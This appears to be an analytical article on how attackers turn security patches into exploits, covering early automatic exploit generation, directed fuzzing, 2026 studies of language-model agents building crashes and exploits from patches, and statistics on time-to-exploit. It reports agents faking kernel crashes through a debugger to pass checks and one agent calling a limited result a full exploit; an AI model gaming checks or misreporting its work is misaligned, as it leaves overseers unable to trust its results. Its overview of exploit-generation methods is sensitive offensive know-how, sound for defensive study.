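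Errata Security's account of the method is too narrow. In the tests that used recorded runs, the formula covered the instructions that handled outside data on its way to the check, so for the backslash flaw the solver produced a web request that reached the vulnerable code. The method thus did some of the work of reaching the function, although the researchers needed an ordinary request that already reached it. When the target is a library and the analysis starts at one of its functions, the method produces arguments for that function. An attacker may still need to find a file or web page that delivers them, which is the difficulty Errata Security describes.

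The objection about working attacks applies to only some of the five cases. The ASP.NET input exposed protected files and the IGMP input froze the machine, so both were already working attacks. The method generated both inputs automatically, although the researchers had to confirm the results by hand because they had no automatic monitor for file disclosure or endless loops.

The other three inputs initially caused only crashes, and the researchers took control by relaunching the attack until the program's memory layout matched. Attackers at the time did much the same, so these were real hijacks. But the paper does not describe an automatic way to turn a crash into a hijack, and Brumley, its lead author, did not later claim one. His slides describe the work as automatically generating inputs that violated new checks, and explicitly exclude control hijacks. *AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues,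 2011), which Brumley co-wrote, adds that the 2008 study speculated about obtaining a root shell, a command prompt with full control of the machine, but never demonstrated it.

The number of successes therefore depends on how "exploit" is defined. Under the paper's broad definition, all five inputs qualify. If the attacker must gain data or control without further work, only the backslash input does. If the method must run the attacker's own code automatically, none qualifies. *Automatic Exploit Generation* notes that industry may mean taking control of a program, while an intelligence agency may include disclosing information and a safety board may include denial of service.

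It is harder to tell how much expert time the method saves. Flake spent ten hours on the PCT flaw, most of them after he had found it, which fits Errata Security's view that most of the work comes later. But he did not separately time how long he took to build an input that triggers the flaw, so it is unclear from his account how many of those hours the 2008 method would have saved.

### Adding the attacker's goal

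The next generation of tools put the attacker's goal into the formula. Heelan (2009), in *Game Over! Thank you for playing Academia*, announced a master's thesis on automatically generating exploits that take control of a program. His method started with an input that caused a crash, described the path it took as a formula, and added a condition for what a successful exploit would look like. Avgerinos and colleagues used a similar formulation, in which an exploit is an input x that satisfies

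Πbug(x) ∧ Πexploit(x) = true.

Here Πbug is the condition for triggering the flaw and Πexploit is the condition for achieving the attacker's goal, which in their tests was to open a command prompt. Inputs that trigger the flaw don't always achieve the goal, and sometimes none do. Suppose a program copies 12 bytes into a block declared as 10 bytes long. The source code is wrong, but compilers commonly round such a block up to 16 bytes, so the extra two do no damage. To learn what an overflow will actually overwrite, the tool has to run the compiled program and examine its memory.

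Avgerinos and colleagues' tool found flaws without needing a patch. It produced 16 working exploits from 14 open-source projects, taking just under two minutes each on average. Two of the exploits were for previously unknown flaws. These results answer Errata Security's main objection, but only under easier conditions. The tool required source code and handled only two simple kinds of memory flaw. It also did not try to overcome two common defences: data-execution prevention, which stops a program from running data as code, and address space layout randomisation, which moves the program's contents to unpredictable places in memory.

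The group's later tool, Mayhem, worked directly on executables. *Automatic Exploit Generation* describes a test on 1,168 programs from the Debian operating system. The researchers ran each program with deliberately awkward inputs and traced the resulting 756 crashes to 52 distinct bugs. They judged by hand that an attacker could use five of the bugs to take control, and Mayhem generated exploits for four of those, each in under 30 seconds. It missed the fifth because of one unnecessary condition in the formula. After the researchers removed that condition, Mayhem generated the exploit in less than five seconds.

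Fewer than one in ten of the bugs that crashed a program could give an attacker control, even with the two defences set aside. A crash is therefore weak evidence of a usable attack. The proportion is probably higher for flaws that vendors patch as security problems, because the Debian bugs came from testing that did not select for serious flaws.

Large programs remained difficult. *Automatic Exploit Generation* reported that in 2013 such tools typically handled programs the size of common Linux utilities, while attackers usually wanted exploits for products such as Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader. Flaws deep inside a program were hard to reach, and complex calculations such as hashes slowed the solver, much as the PNG checksum had blocked the dynamic approach in 2008. Brumley and two colleagues had also found a way to adapt an existing exploit to get past the two defences, but it worked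 only if part of the program stayed at a predictable place in memory.

Heap flaws posed a different problem. The heap is a pool of memory that a program hands out in pieces as it runs, so what lies next to a given piece depends on earlier requests. In *Exploit generation, a specialisation of testing?*, Heelan argued that finding ways to arrange the heap requires an entirely different approach from solving the conditions along one path. The GDI and PNG flaws were both heap flaws, which helps explain why their inputs at first produced crashes and gave control only after repeated attempts. In a later retrospective, *PhD Thesis*, Heelan concluded that his 2009 method could work on poorly protected devices but was not a reasonable way to generate exploits automatically for most real targets.

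### Directed fuzzing

Directed greybox fuzzing is another way to reach changed code, and it doesn't require describing a whole path as a formula. A fuzzer runs a program on many altered inputs and watches for crashes. A directed greybox fuzzer also adds small probes to the program to measure how close each input comes to a chosen location, then concentrates on altering the closest ones. Researchers can use it to study N-days by choosing the code that a patch changed as the location.

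*The Progress, Challenges, and Perspectives of Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2020), a survey, describes two tools that choose their targets in this way. SemFuzz uses the code changes and messages in open-source commits. 1dVul compares executables, so it can work from a commercial vendor's patch. Both can help generate a PoC for a disclosed flaw. Developers can use the same technique to test whether their patch is complete. Work on directed fuzzers has continued, for example in *DeepGo* (2025).

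A fuzzer runs the real program, so it does not need a model of every instruction or a limit on how often a loop repeats. However, it is poor at finding exact values. In the overflow example, every input reaches the new check, but only three numbers fail it, and reaching the check does not help the fuzzer find them. Choosing numbers at random would take more than a billion attempts on average, though many fuzzers also try extreme values, and the largest 32-bit number is one of the three. The PNG flaw would be harder to trigger because almost any random change to the file would invalidate its checksum.

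Even when a directed fuzzer succeeds, it normally produces an input that crashes the program. Someone still has to work out whether the crash is exploitable, arrange the program's memory and get past its defences. Before language models, people did most of that work by hand, at least for large and well-protected programs.

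## How much do language models add?

Language-model agents can now do much of this remaining work. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can read files, run commands and use the results to decide what to try next. If it has the unpatched program and the patch, it can guess at the flaw, write an input to test the guess, see whether the program crashes, and revise the guess.

In each of three studies from 2026, the best agent turned more than half of the patches into a PoC. Reported costs ranged from a few dollars to a little over a hundred dollars per flaw. Two of the studies also tested whether agents could produce working exploits, and the agents did so for fewer than half of the flaws.

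### Three sets of tests

Pu and colleagues tested an agent on 100 Linux kernel flaws from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for demonstrating kernel exploits, so someone had already exploited every flaw. The agent received the source code, the patch and its commit message, but could not search the internet. Any crash of the unpatched kernel counted as a success. The researchers compiled the kernel with a checker that reports an error as soon as code touches memory it should not, so the agent did not have to cause visible damage.

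Xiao and colleagues tested Anthropic's own models on two kinds of software. The first test used 18 patches to SpiderMonkey, the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. For each patch, the models received the changed source lines, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and builds of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the test that Mozilla's developers had added with each fix, because it might have revealed how to trigger the bug. A PoC had to crash the old build but not the new one. An exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript cannot normally reach, again only on the old build.

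The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. The models worked from the old and new program files, public lists of function names, pseudo-code from Ghidra, a comparison from Ghidriff, and Microsoft's advisory. A PoC had to crash Windows, and an exploit had to give an ordinary user the privileges of SYSTEM, an account with full control of the machine.

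*CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents the least information. Its 100 tasks came from 53 open-source projects, but the agents received only compiled programs without function names, and no description of the flaw. A typical program had about 2,800 functions. The researchers tested each PoC on hidden copies of the old and new versions that contained memory checkers. An attack counted as an exploit only if it retrieved a secret from a separate machine running the old version. The researchers then read the logs to check that the agent had not cheated.

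The table shows the results for the best model in each test. The Linux figures are from Pu and colleagues, the Firefox and Windows figures from Xiao and colleagues, and the last column from Wijayadi and colleagues.

| | Linux kernel | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel | Open-source programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws tested | 100 | 18 | 21 | 100 |
| Code supplied | Full source and the patch | Changed source lines; old and new builds | Old and new program files; function names | Old and new program files |
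| Description supplied | Commit message | Component and severity | Microsoft's advisory | None |
| Best model | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 |
| Attempts per flaw | One | Three | Three | One |
| Flaws with a PoC | 56 (56%); 64 after repeats | 14 (78%) | 18 (86%) | 88 (88%) |
| Flaws with an exploit | Not tested | 8 (44%) | 8 (38%) | 20 (20%) |
| Cost | $4 per flaw | Not given | $2,200 for the PoCs; $15,700 for the exploits | $28 per flaw |
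| Time | 19 minutes per flaw | First PoC in 12 minutes; first exploit in just under an hour | First PoC in 31 minutes; all 18 within six hours | 2.1 hours per flaw |

The columns can't be used to rank the models, because the targets, the clues and the number of attempts all differ. The times aren't directly comparable either, because Pu and Wijayadi and their colleagues averaged over every run, including failures, while Xiao and colleagues counted only the fastest successful attempt at each flaw. The cost also depends heavily on the target, at about $140 per successful exploit on the open-source programs and about $2,000 on Windows.

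### From patch to crash

A comparison with directed fuzzing gives some idea of what a language model adds. Pu and colleagues ran their agent on 85 Linux flaws from an earlier study of SyzDirect, a directed fuzzer for the kernel. The agent produced a PoC for 57 of them (67%), taking 17 minutes on average when it succeeded. SyzDirect's developers had reported 42 successes out of 100, averaging 11.7 hours, with ten runs allowed per flaw. Pu and colleagues did not run the two tools side by side, and they dropped 15 of the original 100 flaws because they could not rebuild or start the old systems. But a fuzzer had originally found every flaw in the set, so the selection hardly favoured the agent.

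The agent has an advantage partly because it can read the code that its input has to get past. Requests to the kernel have strict formats, and a fuzzer works poorly unless someone has described those formats in advance. In one run, the agent built a network message that never reached the vulnerable component, so it read the kernel function that sorts such messages and corrected its own mistake. A checksum like the one that blocked the 2008 method should not be much of an obstacle either, because an agent can write a short program to calculate it.

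In the tests by Wijayadi and colleagues, the agent built on GPT-5.6 ran a fuzzer on 34 of the 100 tasks, after reading the code to prepare suitable starting inputs.

When agents fail, they have usually misunderstood the flaw. Pu and colleagues examined 13 flaws that defeated their agent under every condition they tried. In eight cases the agent had the cause wrong or incomplete, in two it could not get the timing right, and in three the test system differed from the one the flaw needed. In one of the eight, both the patch and its message referred to "sets", a type of object in the kernel's firewall. The agent concluded that the kernel was releasing a set too early and pursued that theory, but the object at risk was of another type that neither the patch nor its message mentioned. Human analysts face the same difficulty when the evidence lies outside the changed lines.

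Removing the debugger, which lets the agent pause the kernel and inspect its memory, lowered the main model's success rate by only one percentage point. Agents mostly used it to confirm what they already believed. Race conditions, which are flaws that appear only when two operations overlap in a particular way, were much harder than the other flaws. The agent produced a PoC for 7 of 24 race conditions and 49 of the other 76 flaws.

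The two studies found different effects from written descriptions. When Pu and colleagues removed the commit messages, the main model's success rate fell from 56% to 39%. When Wijayadi and colleagues added descriptions of the flaw to 50 of their tasks, the agent using GPT-5.6 produced 43 PoCs instead of 45. This may be because Wijayadi and colleagues' agents could run both the old and new versions, while Pu and colleagues supplied only the old kernel. An agent with both versions can check its guesses by testing whether an input crashes only the old one, so it depends less on a description. But the studies also used different models and targets, so this explanation is a guess.

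An agent also does worse if it can't choose its own tools. In *Patch2Vuln*, David and Gervais (2026) gave GPT-5.5 prepared extracts from 20 security updates for the Ubuntu operating system, without source code or advisories. The model identified the repaired code in ten. In six of the other ten, the comparison tool or the program that ranked its results had dropped the right function before the model received anything. The model could request only a few kinds of ready-made test, and none produced a crash. The study shows that the result depends on the surrounding system as well as on the model. It does not contradict the 88% that Wijayadi and colleagues report, because David and Gervais were not trying to build exploits and scored explanations rather than crashes.

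### Why crashes outnumber exploits

A crash is only an early step towards an exploit. Wijayadi and colleagues divide the work into four stages: trigger the flaw, corrupt the program's memory, gain a controlled "primitive", and use it to reach the goal. A primitive is a small, reliable form of control over the program, such as reading memory at a chosen address or writing a chosen value there. *ExploitBench* (2026), a benchmark Brumley co-wrote, divides the work into 16 measurable achievements, from running the vulnerable code, through several kinds of primitive, to full exploitation.

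In the study by Wijayadi and colleagues, all three agents crashed an old version of Apache Arrow, a library for handling tables of data, in the same way, but they got different results. The agent using Kimi K3 found that it could corrupt memory but concluded that the damage could not reach anything useful. The agent using Claude Opus 5 concluded that the flaw only allowed reading. The agent using GPT-5.6 rearranged the data so that the program overwrote a small area of memory. It then identified the object stored there, found that the program would later use it to determine which code to run, and took control after more experiments.

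Some of the gap comes from the agents' limited skill. For 22 of the 100 programs, at least one agent produced an exploit. Claude Opus 5 got no further than a crash on 13 of those 22, and Kimi K3 on 17, even though another agent showed that an exploit was possible. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 78 a better attacker could exploit.

The kind of flaw also matters. GPT-5.6 exploited 8 of the 15 flaws in which the program follows an invalid memory address, but only 4 of the 40 in which it reads or writes outside a block of memory. The agent crashed the program using each of the ten flaws that involved releasing memory incorrectly, but exploited only one of them.

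Weaker models fall further behind at building exploits than at producing PoCs. In the Firefox tests by Xiao and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 produced 2 PoCs, Opus 4.8 produced 11 and Mythos Preview produced 14. Mythos Preview built 8 exploits, Opus 4.8 built 2, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built 1 each, and the remaining models built none. On Windows, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each produced 13 PoCs and Opus 4.8 produced 15, not far behind Mythos Preview's 18, but none of the three gained SYSTEM rights. Opus 4.8 came close several times. It could read and write kernel memory and had located the kernel, but it failed to combine these into a complete attack. Wijayadi and colleagues found the same pattern. Claude Opus 5 produced only 3 fewer PoCs than GPT-5.6 but built 6 exploits to GPT-5.6's 20.

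*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated the two stages by giving agents the PoC. It set 45 tasks based on 40 flaws in operating-system kernels. Each task required one specific primitive, such as writing a value to an address, both chosen by the examiner. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, worked from the patch and a description.

| | Patch and description | With a PoC as well |
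|---|---|---|
| Linux | 14 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Windows | 1 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

For this model, then, finding the trigger was a large part of the problem. A PoC was nearly enough on Linux, but on Windows the agent failed at 12 of the 20 tasks even with one. Jang and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the operating system, because the Windows tasks also lacked source code and used different tools and a different kind of primitive. They scored only the primitive, which is one part of an exploit.

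The success rate was lower in a larger test that required complete exploits. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a crashing input for each of 898 flaws in ordinary programs, Google's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview exploited 157 (17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). Wijayadi and colleagues tested three agents on 41 of the same flaws, and together the agents exploited nine. The agents in *ExploitGym* exploited 18 of those 41. They had the source code, a description of each flaw and a record of where the crash happened, which probably helped, although the two studies differed in other ways.

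Common defences widen the gap between crashing a program and exploiting it, because they often leave the crash in place but block the exploit. A stack canary, for example, is a secret value that a program stores near the address a function will return to. An overflow that reaches the address changes the canary first, and the program stops when it detects the change. Wijayadi and colleagues took the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited and rebuilt them with canaries and several other standard protections. The agent still found PoCs for 15 but exploited only two.

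This comparison exaggerates the effect of the defences, since agents often fail to repeat their own successes. In a separate test, Wijayadi and colleagues ran the agent three times on each of 20 tasks. It exploited five of them at least once, but the reported averages imply only seven successes in the 15 attempts at those five. If the agent had tried the 20 original programs again with no added protection, it would probably have failed to repeat at least half of the exploits. The defences very likely account for much of the remaining fall, but the researchers say their test does not isolate the effect.

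Anthropic reports that, of 21 Windows flaws, Mythos Preview produced PoCs for 13 of the 14 that Microsoft had rated less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and for 5 of the 7 with higher ratings. Microsoft's ratings therefore did not indicate how easily the model could cause a crash. But they are forecasts of exploitation, and a crash does not prove them wrong. Better evidence comes from a single case in which the model gained SYSTEM rights through a flaw that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may need to revise a scale that it set with human researchers in mind.

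### How much the patch itself contributes

An agent that succeeds with a patch might have succeeded without it, because the same models can find unknown flaws. Neither Pu and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues ran their tests without the patch. Wijayadi and colleagues did, using GPT-5.6 on 20 of their tasks.

| | Old version only | Old and new versions |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a PoC | 11 of 20 (55%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
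| Flaws with an exploit | 2 of 20 (10%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Average cost per task | $36.59 | $31.42 |

The increase in exploits from 10% to 25% is a difference of three tasks, which could easily be chance. If the new version made no difference and the seven exploits fell at random among the 40 runs, a split at least this uneven would happen about 40% of the time. The same calculation gives about 3% for PoCs, so that difference is more convincing.

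The repeated runs are another reason for caution. Over three runs on 20 tasks, the same agent's success rate averaged 68.3% for PoCs and 11.7% for exploits. That exploit rate is barely above the 10% it achieved without the patched version. Wijayadi and colleagues do not say whether these were the same 20 tasks. If they were, the run with both versions was unusually good, and the patch contributed less than it appears to in the table.

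The logs show how a patch can help. In one task, the agent noticed that a font-handling function had changed, found that the new version checked a length, and exploited the missing check in the old one. In another, the fix recalculated a memory address after the program had moved some data, which revealed that the old version used an outdated address. Without the patched version, the agent never reached the right part of the program. The agent could also run its inputs on the patched version to check that it had hit the right flaw.

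Wijayadi and colleagues checked all 26 successful exploit runs, 20 by GPT-5.6 and six by Claude Opus 5, for signs that differences between the versions had influenced the agent's search. In 17 runs, the differences led the agent directly to the flaw it exploited. In seven, they affected the search less directly, and the remaining two were unclear. GPT-5.6 assigned these labels, including those for its own runs.

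In four of the seven less direct cases, the agent decided that the flaw it had found by comparing the versions was too weak to exploit, so it looked for another. On Ghostscript, a program that processes printable documents, it found that the patched flaw would only leak information, then found a different flaw in the output code that gave it control. The study counts these runs as exploits even though the attacks did not use the patched flaw. It did not test the exploits against the new version, so some may be zero-days that also work on updated machines.

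The PoC figures may include similar cases. The old and new versions differed by a median of about 1,000 lines of source code across 30 or so files, far more than most security fixes need. The test also compared only how the runs of the two versions ended, and did not establish which flaw was responsible. The 88% is therefore best read as the share of tasks in which the agent crashed the old version in a way that no longer worked on the new one.

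A patched file probably helps an agent find and confirm a flaw, and it may make the search slightly cheaper. There is much less evidence that it makes the agent more likely to produce an exploit once it has found a crash.

### From test results to attacks

Xiao and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes the models they tested and whose reputation benefits if its newest model looks capable. Mythos Preview was not among what the researchers call their public models, so most outsiders could not repeat the work. The tests themselves provide some protection, because a secret file or a SYSTEM account is hard to obtain by accident. The researchers also used a second model to look for cheating, which is necessary because Pu and colleagues found four cases in which an agent had used the debugger to alter the kernel and fake a crash.

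The Firefox exploits targeted the JavaScript engine running alone from a command line, not the full browser. The engine is a common way into a browser, but real attacks often have to combine it with other flaws. The Windows flaws all required an attacker who could already run programs on the machine. The researchers chose that type because a script could check the result automatically, and they set up Windows to crash as soon as the model triggered a memory flaw. None of the three sets of flaws is a random sample of patches. The Linux set contains only flaws that someone had already shown to be exploitable, which probably raises the success rate.

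Xiao and colleagues switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, and Wijayadi and colleagues used special access programmes that did the same. An ordinary customer who asked for a kernel exploit might be refused. That protection does not apply to an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, which people can run on their own computers. Kimi K3 produced PoCs for 64 of the 100 programs but no exploits, although it produced one exploit when it also had a description of the flaw.

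People did a lot of the work before the models started. They matched the right old and new files, built virtual machines that reset after each crash, and wrote scripts to compile and test the models' code. On Windows, comparing the files took about two hours, which the reported times exclude. In Xiao and colleagues' study, the best model exploited 8 of 21 selected Windows flaws for $15,700, using a test system that specialists had built. This is weaker than the study's conclusion that one person with no specialised expertise can turn a month of patches into working exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. None of the three studies timed human experts on the same patches, so how much labour the models saved is unknown.

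Other research points the same way, though none of it repeated Anthropic's tests on the same patches. ExploitGym ranked Mythos Preview first, but Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, who co-wrote Anthropic's study, also worked on ExploitGym. *Patch diff to SYSTEM*, from the security company Elastic, describes how a researcher used language models to study Microsoft's January 2026 patches and develop a reliable exploit that gave an ordinary user SYSTEM rights. A skilled person directed that work, so it is better evidence that models assist experts than that they replace them. According to Akamai's *Patch Wednesday*, the company's automated system produces a satisfactory report on the cause and trigger of a Windows flaw more than 80% of the time. That figure is Akamai's own, and the reports are not exploits.

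In *The Mythos We Have At Home*, Holmwood (2026), working alone, built an automatic system for Windows patches and spent roughly $300 on a model to produce one exploit. The agent labelled the result a full exploit, but it worked only if an administrator opened a file on a machine that an administrator had already specially prepared. A day after publishing, Holmwood added a correction saying that the system had fetched the wrong old version of the program. The exploit therefore did not use the catalogued flaw the article had named, though Holmwood maintained that it used a real flaw in that other version. One person can evidently build such a system cheaply, but someone still has to check its output.

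An attacker with a working exploit still has to find vulnerable machines, deliver the exploit to them and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that these steps take time and money, but they did not measure how much. None of the three main studies documents a criminal using a language model to exploit a flaw by studying its patch. Wijayadi and colleagues say that their tests do not measure how often attackers break into real systems, or how quickly they exploit a new patch.

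## How soon do attacks follow a release, and is the patch the cause?

The dates of real attacks are the best evidence of how quickly attackers use new patches. This timing is easier to study for Microsoft's patches, because the company releases most of them on scheduled dates and customers and attackers receive them on the same day.

### Patch Tuesday and Exploit Wednesday

Until 2003 Microsoft released each security fix when it was ready. According to Microsoft's *Reflecting on 20 years of Patch Tuesday* (2023), these irregular releases made it hard for organisations to install critical patches promptly, so the company moved to a weekly schedule and eventually a monthly one. Microsoft's *Inside the MSRC* (2018) dates the change to September 2003 and the first monthly release to October. The monthly releases come out on the second Tuesday, known as Patch Tuesday. CrowdStrike's *Patch Tuesday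 Turns 20* notes that Microsoft still issues occasional emergency fixes on other days.

Attackers can also plan around a fixed release date. Administrators call the day after a release "Exploit Wednesday" because they expect attackers to have studied the new patches overnight. Some people also use the term for attackers holding back a zero-day until just after the release, so that the next scheduled fix is a month away. A burst of attacks on a Wednesday could therefore have either cause.

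The nearest thing to a measurement is a study by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, of 41 flaws disclosed in 2023 that attackers first exploited after the patch. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that attackers exploited 12% of them (5 flaws) within a day, 29% (12) within a week and 56% (23) within a month. The rate fell from five new flaws on the first day to about one a day for the rest of the week and one every two days for the rest of the month. First attacks clustered just after a release, but the sample is small and covers many vendors, most of which do not follow Microsoft's patch schedule.

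A patch also shows defenders what to look for, so an attack first noticed the day after a patch's release may have begun weeks earlier. Bilge and Dumitras's 2012 study, *Before We Knew It*, used antivirus records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. For 11 of them, this early exploitation had been unknown until the study. Some of the five first-day cases in Mandiant's sample may likewise be zero-days that nobody had spotted.

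### Where the exploit came from

Patch diffing is only one source of exploits. Attackers can also adapt a published proof of concept, use a leaked exploit, or keep using a zero-day. We can't tell which of these happened from the interval between patch and attack, as four Windows worms show.

| Worm | Patch | Outbreak | Interval | Source of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blaster | MS03-026, 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 days | Published code, reportedly derived from the patch |
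| Sasser | MS04-011, 13 April 2004 | 30 April 2004 | 17 days | Published code |
| Zotob | MS05-039, 9 August 2005 | 14 August 2005 | 5 days | Published code |
| WannaCry | MS17-010, 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 days | Leaked exploit |

Blaster has the clearest link to patch diffing. According to US court papers, a Chinese research group called Xfocus reverse-engineered Microsoft's patch. Working exploit code based on that analysis was public by late July, about two weeks before the worm appeared, so whoever wrote the worm did not need to understand the patch.

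Zotob's author also reused published code, which appeared within days of the patch. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that whoever wrote that code learned from the patch or the advisory. Microsoft fixed the flaw that Sasser exploited in the same update as the PCT flaw that Flake studied. Flake had a reliable exploit for the PCT flaw in ten hours, while Sasser appeared 17 days after the update.

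WannaCry had the longest interval, but it doesn't show how long patch diffing takes, because the attackers didn't need to read the patch. The worm used EternalBlue, an exploit widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, which must have had it before Microsoft's fix. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploit on 14 April 2017, 31 days after the patch and 28 days before the outbreak. The worm could still spread because many machines lacked the patch.

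New attackers can also start exploiting a zero-day after it is patched. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, a system for sharing documents within an organisation. At least two groups exploited it before Microsoft had a patch, and three more began after patches shipped in late July. The later groups could have learned from the patch, a public exploit or the attacks already under way. Time-to-exploit counts only the first known attack, so it doesn't include the three later groups.

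Readable patches do not always bring quick attacks. CVE-2023-28121 was a simple flaw in WooCommerce Payments, a plugin for the website software WordPress. WordPress plugins ship as source code, so anyone could compare the versions without a disassembler. But Cyber Security News, relaying Mandiant's account, says the flaw was not exploited for three months after disclosure. Attacks reached 1.3 million a day within three days after a weaponized exploit was released. The published exploit was a much more likely trigger than the patch.

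Mandiant found no consistent link between the date a public exploit appeared and the date of the first attack. Of the flaws disclosed in 2023 that had a public proof of concept or exploit, 72% had no known exploitation. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* contrasts the WooCommerce flaw with one in Fortinet's remote-access software, which attackers took much longer to use despite immediate publicity and public exploits. To exploit the Fortinet flaw, an attacker had to corrupt the heap, get past several protections and work through a custom hashing scheme.

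### A mean below zero

Mandiant's average time-to-exploit is the figure people most often cite as evidence that attackers are getting faster.

| Flaws disclosed in | Mean time-to-exploit | Flaws in the sample | Share exploited as zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | – | – |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | – | 61% |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 246 | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 138 | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | – | – |
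| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | – | – |

The first three rows come from Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* and the rest from the two Help Net Security articles. Kutscher (2026) announced the latest figure in *M-Trends 2026* and interpreted it to mean that exploitation was "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". A mean can't establish that, and it is even weaker evidence about attacks that patches set off.

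Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year. They first use five n-days 2, 8, 20, 30 and 60 days after the patch, and five zero-days 3, 7, 10, 20 and 30 days before it. The n-days add up to 120 and the zero-days to −70, for a total of 50, so the mean time from patch to first exploitation is 5 days. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Mean of all flaws | Mean of the n-days |
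|---|---|---|
| None | 5 days | 24 days |
| Attackers began using one zero-day 150 days before its patch, not 30 | −7 days | 24 days |
| Attackers exploit every n-day in half the time | −1 day | 12 days |
| Someone calculates the mean before the two slowest n-day attacks have happened | −5 days | 10 days |

Attacks on patched flaws get faster only when the n-day times are halved. The biggest fall comes from one zero-day that attackers had been using for longer, and that longer use doesn't depend on what they can learn from a patch.

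Mandiant's data have the same weakness. The 2021–22 sample included seven flaws that still had no patch, and the analysts counted days for these only up to the end of the year. According to Duo, the mean would have been 20 days instead of 32 without that rule, which affected only 3% of the flaws. Mandiant also said that exploitation of n-days might have become slightly slower, in which case the fall in the overall mean from 44 days to 32 came from the zero-days.

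The 2023 figures are better evidence that attacks on patched flaws sped up. In the 2021–22 sample, attackers first exploited 29 of 93 n-days (31%) within a month of disclosure and 23 (25%) after more than six months. In 2023, they first exploited 23 of 41 (56%) within a month and 2 (5%) after more than six months. The larger share of zero-days is unlikely to explain the whole fall in the mean from 32 days to 5, because the average n-day and the average zero-day would have to be about 330 days apart. But part of the change may come from the shorter sampling period, since a flaw disclosed early in a two-year period has more time to attract a late attack.

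The next change is harder to explain, because the mean fell below zero in 2024, when the number of zero-days also fell. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 100 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Zero-days may still have made up a larger share of the sample, attackers may have used them for longer before the patch, or n-day attacks may have become quicker. Kutscher gives no separate figure for n-days, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

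The editions aren't strictly comparable either. They cover periods of different lengths, and Duo describes the earlier mean times as measured from disclosure, while the later ones are measured from the patch. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, adds that the 2023 zero-days exclude flaws in products their makers no longer supported. Many first attacks have only an approximate date, such as a month or a quarter. The direction of the trend is probably right, but a difference of a few days between editions means little.

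The average time to exploitation depends heavily on the sample. Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* reports a mean of 745 days for 2020, 296 for 2023 and 44 for 2025, while Mandiant reported 5 days for 2023. Flashpoint also classes more than 80% of the exploited flaws it tracked over four years as n-days, while Mandiant put the share for 2023 at 30%. Patch diffing could explain at most these shares of first attacks in each sample, and the true shares must be lower because attackers have other sources.

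An employee of Picus Security, which sells security testing, makes a much stronger claim in The Hacker News. The article says that defenders used to have weeks or months after a patch because reverse-engineering was slow, but no longer do. It cites a website called the Zero Day Clock, which put the mean at under 24 hours in 2026, compared with about 53 days in 2024. The claim about the past is doubtful, given that Flake needed ten hours in 2004 and Zotob arrived in five days.

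The Clock's trend is doubtful too. Zero Day Clock groups flaws by the year in their CVE number, so it can't yet include attacks that will reach 2026 flaws in later years. This biases recent years downward and can make a mean negative. In the ten-flaw example, leaving out the two slowest attacks takes the mean from 5 days to −5. StackHawk (2026), writing about similar figures, acknowledges the bias but wrongly says it can only pull a number towards zero.

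Older years have the opposite problem. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) argues that almost nobody was tracking exploitation in 2018, the project's first year. If attackers quickly exploited a flaw from 2018 but nobody recorded it until years later, the interval would look much longer than it was. Early intervals that are too long and recent ones that are too short would together produce a steep decline even if attackers had not become faster. The Clock also discards any flaw exploited more than 180 days before disclosure, on the grounds that real zero-day campaigns typically start 30 to 90 days before disclosure, but Bilge and Dumitras found an average of 312 days.

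### First attacks and most attacks

Counting flaws in each time band keeps a few extreme values from skewing the result. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploits, does this using the date a flaw's CVE entry appears. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) covers 884 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025, and its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) adds 495 from the first half of 2026.

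| First known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The share exploited on or before publication had been 23.6% in 2024, so the rise in 2025 did not last. These flaws aren't all zero-days. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* that some were attacked after the vendor published an advisory but before the CVE entry appeared. The table could therefore count an attack developed from the patch as one that came before publication.

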